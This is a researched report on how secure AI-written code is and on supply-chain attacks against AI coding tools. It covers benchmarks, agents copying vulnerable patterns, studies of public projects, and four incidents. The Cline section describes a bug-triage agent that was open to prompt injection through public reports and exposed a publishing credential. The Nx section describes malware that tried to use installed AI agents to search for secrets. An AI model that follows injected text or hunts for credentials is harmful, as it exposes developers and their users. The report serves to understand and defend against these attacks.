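Wu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese technology company Alibaba, built a harder test from 150 real vulnerabilities. A coding agent had to rewrite the affected function, the whole file or a large part of the project, using a description with no mention of security. Six agents produced working code in 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but the code was both working and secure in only 16% to 25% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. In 252 of the tasks, no agent produced working code that was also secure.

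Code can pass every functional test and still be insecure. In one case, an agent running Kimi-K3 rebuilt a component that imports files. It wrote 27 checks of its own and added six more after finding a bug. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read uploaded files with an unsafe setting. Two other agents used the safe setting and passed all the tests.

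The agents did best on memory safety, which covers errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory: 34% of attempts both worked and avoided the flaw. The figure was 18% for access control (who may do what) and below 1% for exposure of private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that a careful programmer includes memory checks anyway, while rules about who may see which data appear in neither the code nor the instructions. The user still gets the flaw, even if it is arguably unfair to fail an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it and a human contractor might have missed it too. The missing clinic check at the dental firm is an access-control flaw, so the models are weak in an area where a mistake could expose 300 clinics' records.

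Newer models do better on at least one test. The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from Endor Labs, another security company, gives agents code from real projects that was once part of a security fix. The agents aren't told about the old flaw, but they are told to follow security best practices. In late April 2026, the top score for code that both worked and was secure was 24%. Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that by September Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 37.4% and GPT-6 Astra 34.1%. That is a large improvement in five months, but of Fable 5.1's 156 working patches, only 67 were secure and the rest still contained the flaw.

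The fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) explains that Endor Labs removes from these scores the cases where it confirms that an agent recalled or looked up the fix. This lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 46.4% to 32.4%, but lowered Fable 5.1's only from 41.3% to 37.4%. Without the correction, Opus 5 would have ranked above Fable 5.1.

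### What happens when the existing code is insecure

Many of these tests use a clean or carefully prepared project, whereas a company's assistant works among years of old code, some of it vulnerable. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether old flaws spread into new code. The ETH Zurich group, which includes some of the researchers behind BaxBench, gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the code nearby.

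In the first setting, three agents each attempted 96 tasks, building 24 web backends in each of four frameworks. For each task, the agent wrote a new application alongside up to five finished ones, which it did not need to read. Sun and colleagues prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application, and also ran the tasks with none present.

Insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbouring code raised it by 4.4. Both effects were modest, but all three agents showed them. Neighbouring code whose flaws could not occur in the new program made little consistent difference. This suggests that the agents were copying particular patterns rather than writing worse code in general.

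The second setting was closer to ordinary work, with 20 matched pairs of tasks in five real projects written in C and C++, including the video software FFmpeg. Sun and colleagues removed code where a memory flaw was known to have occurred and asked the agent to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one version of each pair than in the other.

Five agents made five attempts at each version. On average, the share of attempts that avoided the flaw was 35.4 percentage points lower in the less secure surroundings, with gaps from 25 to 49 points across agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest gap, avoiding the flaw in 91 of 100 attempts in the more secure surroundings and 42 of 100 in the less secure ones.

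The 35.4-point gap should not be applied to code in general. Sun and colleagues started with 1,507 known flaws and looked for those with a similar piece of code elsewhere in the project. They reviewed about 50 candidates by hand and kept 20, in all of which copying was possible. The test also had no neutral version, because an agent can't complete a project without seeing it, so the gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. An attempt counted as working if the project built, which is a weaker check than functional tests.

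The design does provide strong evidence about cause, though. Each pair used the same agent, task and instructions, so the surrounding code is the only plausible explanation for a difference this large.

Changing the instructions altered the size of the effect:

- An instruction to follow the project's existing style made it stronger. In the C and C++ projects, the gaps grew to between 39 and 55 points. This is an ordinary thing for a developer to ask, and usually a sensible one.
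- A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for all five agents in the real projects. In the backend tasks it brought Opus 5 back to its score without neighbours but did nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours, so the agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, good and bad.
- A general reminder to follow security best practices raised scores in both settings. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw every time in the secure surroundings, but only 68% of the time in the insecure ones.

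With either the warning or the reminder, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained in the C and C++ projects.

Sun and colleagues then asked three agents that had just written flawed C and C++ code whether the code contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. In separate copies of the same conversations, Sun and colleagues asked the agents why they had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agents answered that they had followed another part of the project that had a similar flaw.

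An agent's explanation after the fact may not be the real reason for what it did, but here it is consistent with the experiment. The 69.9% figure is encouraging for anyone who plans to add a review step, but Sun and colleagues asked the question only about flawed code, so the figure doesn't show how often the agents would raise a false alarm about sound code. Without that question, the agents seldom mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of the flawed cases and Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

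Sun and colleagues fear a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes a model for the next one. They measured only one step of this cycle, so the worry is reasonable but unproven. Their result still matters for risk classification, because two companies could buy the same assistant and put it in the same class, and the one with more flaws in its old code would probably get more flaws in its new code. None of the classification schemes that the bank or the American lender used includes a question about the state of the code the tool will work on.

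### Why the rates differ, and what they leave out

The table compares the best score in five of the tests.

| Test | Tasks | Security check | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 730 everyday requests | Automatic detectors | 83.8% for security |
| Veracode, summer 2026 | 80 functions with a safe and an unsafe solution | Veracode's own scanner | 68% secure |
| Haynes | Code from past security fixes | Tests written for the original fix | 37.4% working and secure |
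| von Arx and colleagues | 40 new web backends | Test attacks | 36% working and secure |
| Wu and colleagues | 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities | Test attacks | 25.1% working and secure |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with long, complicated fixes in large projects, all in code where the original developers had already made the mistake. Flood tried to imitate the messages developers type on a normal day, so the higher scores are unsurprising.

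An average can depend heavily on which flaw types are tested. With the same models and scanner, Veracode's spring figures would average 84% if it had tested only weak encryption and SQL injection, and 14% if it had tested only cross-site scripting and log injection.

Prompts also affect how secure the code is, though less predictably. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only about one point. Flood found that security instructions improved results for Anthropic's models by 5 to 7 points and for OpenAI's by at most about 1 point, but made four of five locally run models worse. A company that relies on a standard security reminder should test it with the model it uses.

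The software around the model also changes the result. In Flood's test, GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% on its own and 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex app. With added security instructions it reached 83.8%, the best score in the study. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 29% for secure code in the coding tool Cursor, after a middling result in Claude Code. A rate measured on the model alone may therefore be wrong for the product a company buys.

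These rates don't measure the share of flawed code in live software, because the testers deliberately chose tasks in which a flaw was possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant writes 1,000 pieces of code for a firm, of which 50 involve anything security-sensitive. If 40% of those 50 are flawed and reviewers catch 15 of the 20 vulnerabilities, five reach customers. The live rate would then be 0.5% of all the code, which is consistent with a test result of 40%. Five vulnerabilities may still be enough to cause harm, since one was enough in the dental firm's case.

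The rate in real use could also be higher than such a calculation suggests, because testers look for a limited set of flaws and their scores leave out problems outside the code itself, such as a model recommending a package that doesn't exist.

The five tests also don't compare the models with human programmers on the same tasks, so they can't show whether code written with an assistant is more likely to have flaws than code written by hand. People wrote the original vulnerabilities, so even a score as poor as 25% doesn't show that the models are worse than people. Studies of public code and experiments with developers provide better evidence on this question.

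## Does AI-written code make real software less secure?

Laboratory tests measure how often AI models write vulnerable code on tasks where such flaws are likely, but people make the same mistakes. Whether AI makes real software less secure depends on how its code compares with human code in live projects, and on how much more code people produce with its help. In a large 2026 comparison, a smaller share of changes by AI agents than of changes by people contained suspicious code. But the rate varied so much among the AI products that the average is a poor estimate for any one of them, and a lower rate can still mean more flaws in total if people produce enough extra code.

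### Agents and people in public projects

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 37,623 pull requests dated December 2024 to July 2025 from 2,807 public GitHub projects. A pull request is a proposed code change that the people running a project can merge (accept) or reject. Five coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened 33,596 of them under their own names. People opened the other 4,027, all in projects that had also received requests from agents.

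Kraishan searched the added lines in 8,933 of the changes for text patterns associated with eight CWE security flaw types, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes (about 220 of 7,708) and 4.6% of the human ones (about 56 of 1,225). A gap of that size would rarely arise by chance. Two flaw types account for most of it: credentials written into the code (0.9% for agents against 2.2% for humans) and commands that run text as code (0.2% against 0.8%). No flaw type was clearly more common in the agents' changes.

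The share of changes with a match was 1.6% for Cursor and 2.5% for Codex, but 9.5% for Claude Code, about twice the human rate. For credentials alone, Claude Code's rate was 3.3%, compared with 2.2% for people and 0.5% for both Codex and Cursor. Claude Code's changes were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people, and a longer change has more room for a flaw. Kraishan also compared matches per line and found only tiny differences, but this doesn't settle whether size explains the result. Most changes contain no match, so their rate per line is zero however long they are, and the comparison mainly reflects how many changes have any match. The 9.5% also rests on only 241 changes, about 23 of which had a match.

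Kraishan then followed the merged changes for 90 days to see how often projects reverted them, meaning that somebody undid the change.

| Who opened the request | Median lines changed | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63 | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 52 | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 2,094 | 12.5% |
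| Devin | 61 | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. However, reverts don't specifically measure security. A project may undo a change because it was slow or because somebody changed their mind, and it won't undo one because of a vulnerability nobody has noticed. The missing check at the dental firm went unnoticed for four months, longer than Kraishan followed any change.

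A bigger weakness is that the pattern search can match harmless code, as a scanner can, and could easily overlook a flaw like the dental firm's missing check. Access control was one of the models' weak areas in laboratory tests, so agents could plausibly write fewer of the flaws Kraishan searched for and more that no text pattern can catch. Pattern searches are also easy to get wrong. An early version of one pattern matched ordinary import lines and inflated the count for that flaw type about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

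The two groups in Kraishan's study are less closely matched than they appear. Only 9,750 of the agents' requests came from the 810 projects that supplied the human ones. Nobody assigned the tasks at random, and developers may give agents small, well-specified jobs and keep the awkward ones for themselves. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) criticizes research on public projects more generally for not comparing AI and human code written for the same function. Some of the "human" changes probably contain AI-written code too, since developers who accept a code assistant's suggestions still open the request under their own names.

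The projects were all public and fairly popular, so they may get more outside scrutiny than a bank's payments system. The agents of July 2025 are also well out of date now. Kraishan's study is good evidence that agents did not fill these projects with obvious flaws, but much weaker evidence about subtle flaws, private code or the agents companies use today.

### Code that developers labelled as AI-written

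Some developers credit an AI tool in a code comment, such as "written with ChatGPT". For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub in February 2024 for such comments and collected 7,703 files in three programming languages. A scanner found at least one CWE weakness in 861 of the 7,117 files they analysed, or 12.1%. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python files from the two most common tools, and about 9% for JavaScript.

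That 12.1% can't be compared directly with Kraishan's two rates, which are much lower. Schreiber and Tippe counted whole files instead of changes, and their scanner covers 123 flaw types for Python and 170 for JavaScript, while Kraishan searched for eight. Schreiber and Tippe also had no human-written files for comparison, so their study doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse.

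An AI may not have written all of the flawed code. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below a comment crediting an AI tool as that tool's work, but the median distance from the comment to the first flaw was 43 lines, far enough that a person could have written that part. More than nine in ten of the files credited ChatGPT. In 2024, developers mostly copied code from ChatGPT by hand, so the result doesn't transfer easily to an agent that works inside a project.

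*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) reports weaknesses in 29.5% of Python snippets and 24.2% of JavaScript snippets, from a sample of 733. The JavaScript rate is nearly three times Schreiber and Tippe's, although both samples came from public projects on GitHub. Differences in sampling and scanning can evidently change the measured rate more than most real differences between tools would.

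The rates in public projects are still lower than those in laboratory tests. When Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave four Claude models a set of security-sensitive tasks, only 31% to 54% of their first drafts had no scanner findings. Testers choose tasks where a flaw is possible, which explains part of the difference. Developers may also fix some errors before they publish. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that studies of public projects cannot detect errors caught before the code is saved to the project's history. Missing these errors makes the studies less useful for judging the models but not for judging the software, because only the flaws that remain can hurt users.

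### Known vulnerabilities traced back to AI

Researchers at Georgia Tech work in the opposite direction, starting with disclosed vulnerabilities and checking whether an AI tool wrote the faulty code. Their tracker is called the Vibe Security Radar, after "vibe coding", slang for building software by telling an AI what to make and paying little attention to the code.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes the process, which is mostly automatic. The system finds the change that fixed a disclosed vulnerability, then uses the project's history to identify the earlier change that introduced the vulnerability. It checks that earlier change for the signature of an AI tool, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. Finally, a language model evaluates whether the change caused the vulnerability.

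Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 vulnerabilities in its latest count, which covers 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026. It rates 43 of them high or critical. One, in the application MyTube, let a person with no account become an administrator. Another was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that many other products include, although exploiting it required physical access to the device.

These cases confirm that AI-written code has put real vulnerabilities into released software, which pattern searches cannot establish, but they don't show that anyone was harmed. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, the researcher Hanqing Zhao warns that "the vulnerabilities we found lead to breaches", but a CVE record only shows that a flaw existed. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports research in which attackers had exploited 1.3% of the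 vulnerabilities that AI tools discovered, the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. If that rate applied to the radar's list, attackers would have exploited about one of the 78.

The true number of AI-written vulnerabilities is almost certainly higher than the radar's count. The radar misses AI tools that leave no signature, and it covers only flaws with a public fix, which was available for 24% of the 46,831 advisories (public warnings about vulnerabilities) it had scanned. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times the count, which was then 74. He bases this partly on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. He believes its developers relied heavily on AI, but most traces of AI use are gone and he could confirm only about 20 cases. Multiplying by ten based on projects like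 OpenClaw is a guess, since other projects may leave their signatures intact.

Dividing 78 by 46,831 does not show that AI causes 0.2% of vulnerabilities. As Zhao also points out, some of the remaining advisories may well involve AI that the researchers could not detect.

The count also doesn't give a rate of flaws in AI-written code, because nobody knows how much of that code exists. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the radar found 6 cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. If January's cases came from 100,000 AI-written changes and March's from 600,000, the rate would have fallen slightly, from 6 per 100,000 changes to 5.8. If March's cases came from only 200,000 changes, the rate would have nearly tripled.

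Growth in reporting explains little of this rise. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that the number of CVEs GitHub publishes grew by 10% to 16% a quarter in 2025. That is far too slow to explain a sixfold increase in two months. A single project, OpenClaw, may explain more of the rise, since five of the ten recent entries on the radar's page are flaws in it.

Since then, AI tools have made CVE counts even harder to interpret by finding many old flaws. According to the research organisation Epoch AI (2026), notable organisations published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record before April. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cautions that such a rise reflects better visibility as well as declining quality. A higher radar count for summer 2026 could therefore simply mean that people had searched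 harder.

### Experiments with developers

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can give people the same task with and without an AI tool. The two best-known experiments, both from 2022, had partly conflicting results.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 33 people an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model of the time and left 14 without one. Two-thirds of the 47 participants were undergraduates. They had up to two hours for small security-related tasks, such as encrypting a message or opening a file only if it was in a permitted folder. On four of the five tasks analysed, the people with the assistant wrote insecure answers more often. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

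In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write the functions for a shopping list in the programming language C. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students wrote themselves and 36% were in suggestions they accepted. Sandoval and colleagues concluded that the assistant introduced no new security risk, which slightly overstates their result because it leaves room for a small increase.

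The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Perry and colleagues also included one task in C, where the results were mixed, so the assistant may have harmed security more in some languages and tasks than in others. Both experiments used models that are now more than four years old, so they provide little evidence about current tools.

Two experiments from 2026 found no significant effect on security in either direction. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build part of a web application. They assigned a third to use no AI, a third to use the free version of Google's Gemini and a third to use the paid version. Among the 138 whose programs worked, average security scores out of five were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. Scores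 were higher with AI, but the differences could be due to chance. Programming experience made a clearer difference.

The results varied by type of flaw. Without AI, 40% of the developers stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those who used Gemini. SQL injection flaws were also half as common with AI. But in both groups, attackers could get about 95% of the programs to accept a request that the user never meant to send, and around 84% of the programs failed to check their input properly. Gemini seems to have helped with well-known mistakes but had almost no effect on the rest, much as the models Veracode tested handled SQL injection well and log injection badly.

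Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks each, one to do with GitHub Copilot and one without. The first task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the second was to let a program read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission. Although the developers were told that security would be assessed, no solution was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the first task, 19 of the 22 developers without Copilot allowed outdated encryption, as did 18 of the 22 with it.

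Mousavi and colleagues also asked the developers whether they had solved each task securely. Across the two tasks, developers recognised that their code was insecure in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and in 3 of 44 with it. The difference is consistent with the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found, but it was not statistically significant. These results suggest that developers overrate the security of their code even without AI, and that AI may make this somewhat worse.

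One reason may be that developers who use AI start thinking about security later in the process. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional software engineers, found that attention to security shifted from writing code to reviewing it. In the Copilot experiment, only two of the 44 developers deliberately mentioned security in their prompts.

With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers finished a working Gmail program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. All 30 working programs were insecure. Although Copilot did not make individual programs significantly less secure, the group that used it produced twice as many working, insecure programs.

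### Fewer flaws per change, more flaws in total

The same thing could happen in a company, because a tool that makes fewer mistakes per change can still add more mistakes in total if people use it to make many more changes. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and suspicious patterns appear at the rates Kraishan found.

| Who makes the changes | Changes a month | Changes with a suspicious pattern |
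|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,000 | 46 |
| Agents only, same output | 1,000 | 29 |
| Agents only, 1.6 times the output | 1,590 | 46 |
| Agents only, three times the output | 3,000 | 87 |
| People as before, plus as many agent changes | 2,000 | 75 |
| Claude Code only, at its rate in 2025 | 1,000 | 95 |

If agents replace people, the total rises once output exceeds about 1.6 times its current level (4.6% divided by 2.9%). For a tool with Claude Code's rate in this sample, the total would roughly double even if output stayed the same. If agents instead work alongside people whose output doesn't change, the total rises with the first agent change.

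The growth in output is hard to establish. Schreiber and Tippe cite a GitHub figure that Copilot improves developers' productivity by about 55%. If that means developers make 55% more changes, the company would have 45 suspicious changes a month instead of 46. If it means each task takes 55% less time, output could more than double, which would bring the total to 64. GitHub sells Copilot, so there is reason to treat the figure with caution under either reading.

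Independent experiments give mixed results on speed. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, developers finished the Gmail task in 23 minutes on average with Copilot and 62 minutes without it. Jost and colleagues found no significant difference in time between their three groups. A single exercise is also a poor guide to speed over a month at work, when developers spend much of their time in meetings, waiting for reviews or deciding what to build.

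Vendors' adoption figures are even less useful here. Mousavi and colleagues repeat a claim that around 90% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, use Copilot, but a company with one team of users could count towards that figure. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) quotes GitHub's estimate that more than 1.1 million public projects adopted AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025. Both figures suggest that the tools are widespread, but neither shows how many extra changes developers made with them.

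Even if output has grown enough, a higher total doesn't always make a company less secure. Some of the extra changes may repair old vulnerabilities, and others may go into small internal programs that no outsider can reach. The same models can also search existing code for flaws, so a company that uses them both to write code and to check it might end up with fewer vulnerabilities overall.

The volume argument is strongest where a company puts the extra code straight into exposed systems and has no more reviewers than before. If the dental firm ships three times as many changes and one more of them exposes patient records, a lower rate of flaws per change doesn't help its 300 clinics. To find out whether the tool made that breach more likely, the firm would have to compare all the code it released with the tool to what it would have released without it, because comparing one AI-written change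 with one human change would miss the effect of the extra volume. The bank's committee in Vienna would miss it too, because it asked whether the consequences of an error would be minor but not how many more changes the bank's 400 programmers would make.

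## How have attackers used AI coding tools to reach the software supply chain?

In four public incidents between July 2025 and October 2026, attackers tampered with an AI coding tool, passed off a malicious copy as the real one, or tried to use AI tools on victims' computers to look for secrets. The attack on a set of packages called Nx probably did the most damage, but it would have gone much the same way without AI. In the two most recent incidents, an AI agent's access or records helped expose the credentials used in the attack.

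### Why attackers want a developer's machine

A developer's computer holds credentials for the code, databases and cloud servers she uses all day. She also uses it to write, and often publish, software that other people install. An attacker who took over the computer of the dental firm's developer could steal the firm's files, but could also add malicious code to the next update. All 300 clinics would install that update because it came from a supplier they trust.

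A theft that had nothing to do with AI coding tools shows how much harm a software supply chain attack can do. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), a review for Google's threat intelligence and incident response teams, describes how North Korean attackers reportedly tricked their way onto one developer's machine at a cryptocurrency software company. From there they altered the company's software so that it changed a customer's transactions. The customer lost about $1.4 billion, although the attackers never touched its own systems.

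Developers also install a lot of code written by other people. Many JavaScript packages come from npm, a public registry, and add-ons for code editors, known as extensions, come from online marketplaces. AI coding tools are distributed through the same channels, so attackers can tamper with them there too. These tools differ from most packages in what they can do once installed, since coding agents routinely read files and run commands.

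The vendors don't report how customers had classified the tools involved in these incidents. Amazon Q, Cline and Claude Code would presumably fall outside Annex III of the EU AI Act, as tools for writing code normally do. Their code-completion features would fit a typical company's lowest risk tier, but their agent features might belong in a higher one.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In July 2025, AWS found that an attacker had put malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the tool's extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to a credential in the extension's build system that gave more access than necessary. The attacker used the credential to add the code to the extension's public project, and the next release automatically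 included it.

According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025), the added commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Developers often have access to both, so the damage could have extended well beyond one laptop. If a developer could administer the company's live servers, the company might have lost a working service.

The malicious code could not run because it contained a syntax error. AWS inspected it and concluded that it had changed no services or customer environments. The company replaced the credential, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version, 1.85.0. It also told customers to remove any remaining copies of 1.84.0.

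AWS did not say how many installations there were or when version 1.84.0 was released, so the size and length of the exposure are unclear. No harm has been confirmed, but the safeguards had little to do with that. The code passed through the release process and reached customers, and it failed because the attacker made a mistake.

### Nx, August 2025

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several packages from Nx, a set of tools for building and managing large software projects. The malicious versions stayed on npm for four hours. According to *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' own account, written by Strumpflohner, they searched users' computers for sensitive data and tried to use AI tools already installed there, such as Claude and Gemini. They then posted the results in public projects on GitHub.

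The maintainers' advisory, copied in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), adds that these projects appeared under the victims' own accounts. The projects were public, so anyone could read the stolen secrets. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports more than 1,400 of them. The malware looked for keys to GitHub, npm and remote computers, as well as cryptocurrency wallets and AI tool settings.

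Two days later, according to security vendor Safety's timeline, *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the attackers used stolen credentials to log into victims' GitHub accounts and made some private projects public. This harm is confirmed, and it spread to many developers whose only connection was that they used Nx.

The number of people exposed is harder to establish. Strumpflohner gives about 6 million installations a week, while The Hacker News (2025) gives over 3.5 million weekly downloads for the main package. If 6 million installations were spread evenly over a week, there would be about 143,000 every four hours. Far fewer machines were probably infected, because many projects stick to an older version and one machine may install the same package repeatedly. The 1,400 public projects are a better guide to the number of successful thefts, although some victims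 may have had more than one project.

Some people received the malicious packages without choosing to update. According to Safety, the Nx team discovered early on 27 August that its Visual Studio Code extension had been installing them automatically. The team released a version without that feature five hours later.

The attackers broke in without AI, by exploiting a flaw in an automated build process and stealing the credential that Nx used for publishing. Nx had regular security audits and required a human to approve every change, but Strumpflohner says it made a critical mistake in letting anyone who got into the project's trusted environment also publish to npm. Nx has since required a person to approve each release, and it no longer keeps a long-lasting publishing credential.

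The maintainers say the malware tried to use local AI tools to search for secrets, but they don't report how much those tools found. The malware also scanned files itself, so it could have stolen plenty without them. Still, an AI agent with permission to read a developer's files gives an intruder a capable search tool that the victim has already installed and approved.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes such a theft from the second half of 2025. The attackers used a language model to automate the search for credentials and went from a developer's machine to full administrative control of a cloud environment in under 72 hours. Google Cloud's summary doesn't name the package that let them in, but the date and the use of AI both fit the Nx attack, so this may be the same campaign and should not count as a fifth incident.

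### Cline, February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on npm. The only change was that installing Cline also installed the AI agent OpenClaw without asking. Cline's *Post-mortem* reports that the company had replaced it with a corrected version by 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later. The official advisory, copied in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), gives the same time for the unauthorised release.

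Cline reports that the attacker took no user data and that its extensions for code editors were unaffected. It doesn't say how many people installed the bad version. It also states that OpenClaw poses no security risk, which understates the risk. OpenClaw has many known flaws that need regular fixes, and a developer who doesn't know it is installed is unlikely to update it. But nobody has reported damage from these installations, so on present evidence the harm was contained.

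How the publishing credential became exposed is more worrying than what the attacker did with it. On 21 December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent to sort bug reports submitted through GitHub. The agent could run commands and read reports from anyone with a GitHub account, which left it open to prompt injection. It had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared part of the build system with the release process, which held the publishing credentials.

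Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January. Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the exposed credentials. But for npm, it deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one working, and someone used it eight days later. Cline explains how an attacker could have obtained the credential, but not who did or when. It checked every release since 21 December and found no other unauthorised version.

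Cline doesn't say whether or how it classified the agent. The agent would presumably fall outside Annex III, since sorting bug reports is not a listed use. A company committee might also have had few concerns, because the reports were public and a wrong label would do little harm. A careful committee would have had grounds to object, since the agent acted without a person approving each step and responded to people outside the company. But the danger came from whose text the agent read and which credentials it could reach, and the usual forms don't include questions about either.

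Of the four incidents, this one comes closest to showing that a tool with a harmless purpose can help cause serious harm. The agent gave outsiders a possible way to get a credential that could publish software to every user of the command-line tool. Two human failures, the ignored report and the wrong deletion, then kept that credential useful to an attacker. The outcome was mild mainly because the intruder chose to install a legitimate program. Someone with the same credential could have published malware like that in the Nx packages.

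### Cursor's marketplace, October 2026

Cursor makes an AI code editor and runs a marketplace for its extensions. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace supplied a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, gives a maximum of 5,000 affected users. The company later said that these users had requested particular versions from the marketplace that day and might have received the malicious copy.

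The false extension collected details such as the user's name, operating system, email address and internet address. It also tried to create a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to return to the machine. Cursor found that this would fail except in unusual circumstances, partly because the code had errors and partly because the extension lacked administrator rights on most machines. Cursor still told affected users to replace any credentials on those machines, and warned that removing the extension might not be enough. It hasn't reported that the attacker took control of any user's computer this way.

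Anthropic's distribution channels were not involved. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, cites an Anthropic staff member who said the official versions were fine. Cursor agreed that Anthropic's product had no flaw.

Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reported that the false extension was the last step of a longer intrusion. Cursor had been sharing data with Fireworks, an outside company that helped it train and run AI models. Fireworks exposed an access key, and the attacker used it to copy coding agent traces, which are records of what an agent did during a session. Most of the traces dated from 2025, and a small number contained credentials that nobody had removed.

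The attacker used those credentials to get into some of the business services that Cursor uses, and then reached archived source code, some customer support emails, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team. Finally, the attacker used a credential stolen from Cursor's internal systems to put the false extension in the marketplace. Cursor last saw activity by the attacker on 1 November and blocked it.

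Cursor says that under 0.05% of users had traces exposed and under 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed. For every million users, 0.05% would be 500 people. Customers' code projects, Cursor's own app and the sessions of people who used its Privacy Mode were not affected. The harm to Cursor was clearly at the organisation level, because it lost confidential data and switched off some of its services while it investigated. Part of the harm spread beyond Cursor, because customers' credentials and emails were also exposed.

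Cursor doesn't say whose sessions contained the credentials that gave access to its business services. Some of the session traces probably came from its own staff, since the credentials were for Cursor's tools. If so, an internal AI tool doing routine programming work had copied Cursor's credentials into a trace, and that trace had gone to another company.

A company could easily miss this when it classifies a coding agent. When asked about sensitive data, reviewers think of what the agent handles while it works. Here the damage came from old records at a supplier's supplier, more than a year after some of the sessions may have taken place. Cursor offered a setting that would have kept users' sessions out of the shared data, so a company that had asked where the records went could have reduced the risk.

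### What AI contributed to each attack

The four incidents are often grouped together as attacks on AI coding tools, but AI mattered much more in some than in others.

| Incident | Part played by AI tools | Could it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | The attacker tampered with one | Yes, to any extension with the same weakness in its build system |
| Nx | Malware tried to use them to search for secrets | Yes, including most or all of the theft |
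| Cline | The attacker tampered with one, and a separate agent exposed the publishing credential | Probably not by this route |
| Cursor | The attacker impersonated one, and agents' records contained credentials | The false extension could have copied any popular product, but the way in depended on agents' records |

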